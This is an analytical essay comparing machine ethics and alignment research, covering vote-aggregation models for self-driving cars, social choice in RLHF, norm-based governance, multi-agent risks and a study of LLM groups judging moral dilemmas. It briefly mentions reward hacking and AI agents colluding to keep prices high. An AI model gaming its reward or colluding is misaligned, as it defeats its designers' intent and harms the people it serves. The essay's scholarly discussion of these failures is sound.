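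In *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (2023), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi replaced the three categories with a continuum from entirely imposed to entirely inferred morality. Rules written in logic are at the imposed end. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's choices between alternative answers, is near the inferred end. A continuum suits systems that mix imposed and inferred morality in different proportions, though someone still has to decide how much of a model's morality its designers imposed.

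### Machine ethics and alignment

RLHF usually counts as alignment research, while most of the 2018 table counts as machine ethics. Vishwanath and Slavkovik tried to explain the difference. In their account, machine ethics researchers start from moral philosophy and try to build ethical theories into agents, so that the agents can recognise what matters morally and act well. Alignment researchers instead look for values that people share, often using political philosophy, which offers ways for people who disagree about morality to settle on common principles.

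Vishwanath and Slavkovik trace the concern with alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine while it operates, we had better be sure that its purpose matches ours. Much of the later work on alignment deals with failures such as reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Vishwanath and Slavkovik consider the connection between this work and ethics "rather weak".

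They also suggest that researchers in one field are pessimistic about AI, while those in the other believe it can do good. This contrast is doubtful, because Tolmeijer and colleagues list fear of AI's negative consequences among the main reasons people give for working on machine ethics. Vishwanath and Slavkovik also stretch the term "overlapping consensus" when they describe RLHF as a way of collecting one. In political philosophy, the term means principles that people with different moral outlooks can all accept for their own reasons. People who rate a chatbot's answers may disagree, and training on their ratings does not make them agree.

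Vishwanath and Slavkovik are more convincing on the weaknesses of each field. Philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory, and machines said to follow one often implement only part of it. Relying on human values instead requires deciding whose values count, and a model may need repeated retraining as values change. They think neither field is closer than the other to making AI behave ethically.

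If machine ethics and alignment are distinguished by where a system's values come from, the resulting groups do not match the 2018 survey's individual and collective frameworks. Berreby and colleagues' program belongs to machine ethics because it applies stated ethical principles. Noothigattu and colleagues' system is closer to alignment because it takes its values from the public. Wu and Lin's method is also closer to alignment because it learns from ordinary human behaviour, but Yu and colleagues classed it as individual.

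## Whether individual and collective decisions are separate problems

The survey's labels match other schemes so poorly partly because "collective" covers two different problems. Noothigattu and colleagues combine many people's moral judgments into one policy, which a single car could carry out. Singh proposes rules for a group whose members still make their own decisions. Solving one problem does not solve the other. Two cars that follow different fair policies can still collide, and a well-governed group can have norms that most of the people affected would reject.

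### Combining many judgments

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, start from the fact that ethicists have not agreed on principles that a programmer could simply write down. They propose to approximate what society would choose instead, in four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes, such as two groups of possible victims.
2. From each person's answers, the program learns how much weight that person gives to each feature of an outcome.
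3. The program averages everyone's weights into a single model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, it scores the available options with the averaged model and picks the highest.

The last step applies only when the car has no technical solution and the law does not settle the matter. The data came from 1.3 million users of the Moral Machine website, who made about 18 million comparisons. The model has 23 features, including the number of characters and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

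An invented example shows a possible effect of averaging. Three voters care about lives saved and about upholding the law. Option A scores 2 on lives and 0 on law, and option B scores 1 on each. A voter's score for an option is the sum of its feature scores, each multiplied by the weight that voter gives the feature.

| | Weight on lives | Weight on law | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
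| Voter 1 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Voter 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Two of the three voters prefer A, but the averaged model picks B because voter 3's weights are larger. The model assumes that everyone's judgments contain the same amount of random noise, so people who answer more consistently have larger weights. Voters 1 and 2 would choose A about 98% of the time, and voter 3 almost never would. Consistency does not seem like a good reason to give anyone extra influence. If we scaled each voter's weights to the same overall length before averaging, A would narrowly win.

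Such reversals seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model's choices with the winners of a Borda count over the individual models. A Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. The two methods chose the same option in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. But this test did not check the accuracy of the individual models, which may be rough because the average voter had made only 14 comparisons. In a simulation with ten features, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter produced the correct winner 84% of the time.

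Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, found a different problem in a model with two groups, each with uniform preferences, where everyone's weights have the same length. Even if everybody answers honestly, the minority wins a smaller share of disputed cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge. By their formula, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputes when the two sets of weights are at right angles, and about 13% when the angle is 150 degrees. If people can misreport their preferences, the majority can steer the average in any direction. Whenever the groups' reports are stable, the majority wins every dispute.

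The title is a little unfair to averaging, because a simple majority vote on each case would give this minority nothing even when everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues also discuss following the preferences of one person picked at random. This removes the incentive to lie, but they think it has serious drawbacks.

### Governing many agents

Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* addresses quite a different problem. His main example is the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a thirty-year, $400 million project in which laboratories, teachers and members of the public share underwater vehicles, sensors and data. No participant has authority over the others, and their interests only partly coincide. They had been settling conflicts by ad hoc negotiation, which would not work with thousands of participants and millions of datasets.

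Singh represents each participant by a software agent and states the rules between them as norms. A norm specifies whom it applies to, towards whom, within which organisation, under what condition and with what result. There are five types:

- **Commitment:** a researcher who borrows an instrument will return it within an hour of being asked.
- **Authorisation:** an owner allows a colleague to use an instrument between seven and nine this evening.
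- **Prohibition:** a borrower may not change the instrument's firmware.
- **Sanction:** a borrower who does so gets a poor rating.
- **Power:** an administrator can admit a new member by creating an account.

Power differs from authorisation because people are sometimes able to do things they lack permission to do. If the administrator creates an account that the membership department has not approved, the new member is still admitted, but the organisation may later revoke the account and punish the administrator.

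The software can block unauthorised actions inside the system, but it cannot stop a member from publishing shared data on an outside website. Singh therefore attaches a sanction to every prohibition on outside conduct and lets members complain to the organisation. He also allows for justified violations. In one scenario, a researcher breaks an agreement by telling the press about a dangerous algal bloom, and the organisation excuses her because she acted to protect public health.

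Singh explicitly sets aside the question of how norms arise. His framework would work the same way whether participants voted on the norms or an authority imposed them. The norms also don't have to be ethical in any strong sense, since one of his examples is switching an instrument to power-saving mode after an experiment.

Neither paper fits the survey's definition of a collective framework very well, because that definition requires several agents to reach an ethical decision together. Singh's participants don't have to agree on a course of action, and Noothigattu and colleagues' voters vote long before the car decides.

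### The same problems in alignment research

Alignment researchers have continued to work on combining judgments, now often those of people who rate a language model's answers. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that RLHF usually assumes a single true standard behind everyone's ratings. If the raters have different standards, training still combines their views, by a rule that perhaps nobody chose deliberately.

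The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

- Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs looks at the three head-to-head contests. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest of these results (A over B) and B comes first.

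Noothigattu and colleagues had proved that all the common voting rules yield the same winner when applied to their averaged model. The two results are compatible because a single set of average weights cannot produce a cycle. The averaging resolves most disagreements before their system reaches the voting step.

No rule for combining people's preferences avoids every difficulty. Arrow's theorem, from the 1950s, concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, it must always follow the same voter. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that designers should knowingly relax at least one requirement. They also ask who should give feedback, and suggest selecting those people with methods used to choose representative citizens' assemblies.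 A more recent survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), reports conditions under which alignment methods provably violate desirable properties like those in Arrow's theorem.

Most research on governing agents now comes from the field of multi-agent safety. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, for example by keeping prices high.

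To demonstrate miscoordination, they trained one language model on the US practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows that two agents can each follow a reasonable rule and still block an ambulance. The researchers built the clash into the experiment, so the failure rate is not an estimate for real traffic.

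Hammond and colleagues therefore argue that aligning each system with its own user is not enough. They add that most safety research has assumed a single AI system and often a single human.

Critch and Krueger had already described these situations more exactly in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They classify each situation by whether one or several humans delegate a task and whether one or several AI systems receive it, which gives four cases: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. Noothigattu and colleagues' car is multi/single, because many people delegate to one machine, and Singh's observatory is multi/multi. A company that runs a team of agents is single/multi, a case the 2018 survey does not separate from the others.

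This scheme makes the survey's ambiguity easy to see, but it is also ambiguous about what counts as one system. A thousand cars running the same averaged model could count as one system or as a thousand. It would be better to count them as one when asking whose values the model contains, and as a thousand when asking whether the cars will get in each other's way.

### Is the line worth keeping?

Woodgate and Ajmeri give a reason to keep the division between individual and collective decisions. They distinguish micro ethics, which concerns a single agent's decisions, from macro ethics, which concerns the governance of the whole system of people and agents. They think fairness requires the wider view, because stakeholders may hold different values and a system's norms may conflict. But one of their examples is a smart-home agent that decides when to turn on the heating for several residents.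 Only one agent acts in that example, and it has to combine the residents' wishes. Macro ethics therefore covers this problem as well as the governance of whole systems, as does the survey's collective category.

The tests that researchers use also provide some evidence. In their review of reinforcement learning, Vishwanath and colleagues found that research teams rarely shared test settings. The only family of examples with "real traction" was the fair sharing of resources among several agents. In some of these tests, agents forage on a grid and can share food or steal it, and in another, several communities divide a water supply. The measure of success is whether the community can support all its members, which nobody can determine by watching a single agent. However, the family contains only seven papers, and researchers may have chosen it because fairness is easy to measure there.

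The same review also gives a small reason to doubt the distinction between individual and collective decisions. Vishwanath and colleagues noticed several uses of multi-agent learning but did not give it a category, "for simplicity's sake". They could evidently describe the field without one, but since they made that choice for convenience, it is weak evidence about whether the problems differ.

A more serious objection is that one agent can carry out a policy set by vote. When it makes a decision, Noothigattu and colleagues' car scores its options and acts alone, much like any agent in the individual category. Noothigattu and colleagues also trace the idea of holding a vote among models of people's values to the 2017 paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which the survey classed as individual.

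Designers can even turn one problem into the other. If two neighbours each have an agent to negotiate over a shared garden, the agents may fail to reach a deal. Sharing one agent removes the need for negotiation, but that agent must weigh the neighbours' wishes against each other. Hammond and colleagues describe sharing an agent as a partial solution. It requires what they call pluralistic alignment, which means making a system respect the values of everyone it acts for. They note that some researchers doubt that combining preferences is the right way to do this.

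These objections count against a distinction based on whose values go into a decision, since almost any agent may draw on many people's values. They are weaker against a distinction between one agent acting alone and several interacting, because interaction can change what agents do.

### Language models alone and in groups

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*. They gave six language models standard moral dilemmas and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to cause harm for a greater benefit. In one condition, each model answered alone. In the other, two or three copies of the same model were told to work towards a shared judgment, discussed the dilemma for six rounds, and then each reflected privately. The researchers ran every trial three times.

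The groups were more willing than models alone to accept harm in "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing one person to his death to save five. Their odds of giving a higher rating were about 1.8 times as great, and groups of two and three did not differ significantly from each other. All six models shifted, although GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that will kill one person to save many.

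The members of each group were copies of one model, so the average rating of three copies that never communicate should be about the same as the rating of one. The shift must have come from something in the discussion, and a developer who tested only the single model would have missed it.

It is less clear which part of the discussion caused the change. The models that answered alone did not go through six rounds of argument, so longer deliberation may explain part of it. A single model arguing with itself for six rounds would be a useful comparison. The instruction to seek agreement may also have mattered.

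Keshmirian and colleagues cite research in which human groups also became more utilitarian, because they grew more sensitive to consequences. They conclude that the models' reasons differ from people's and from one another's. This conclusion is less well supported. They report that groups of models became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but their estimates for the separate models show the opposite in five of six cases.

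The experiment also tested only small groups of identical models, all released by spring 2025, on hypothetical dilemmas. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest assigning the members different starting positions, which might strengthen or weaken the shift. The results are a reason to evaluate models together as well as alone, but they cannot be used to predict which way another group will shift until someone tests groups with mixed starting positions.
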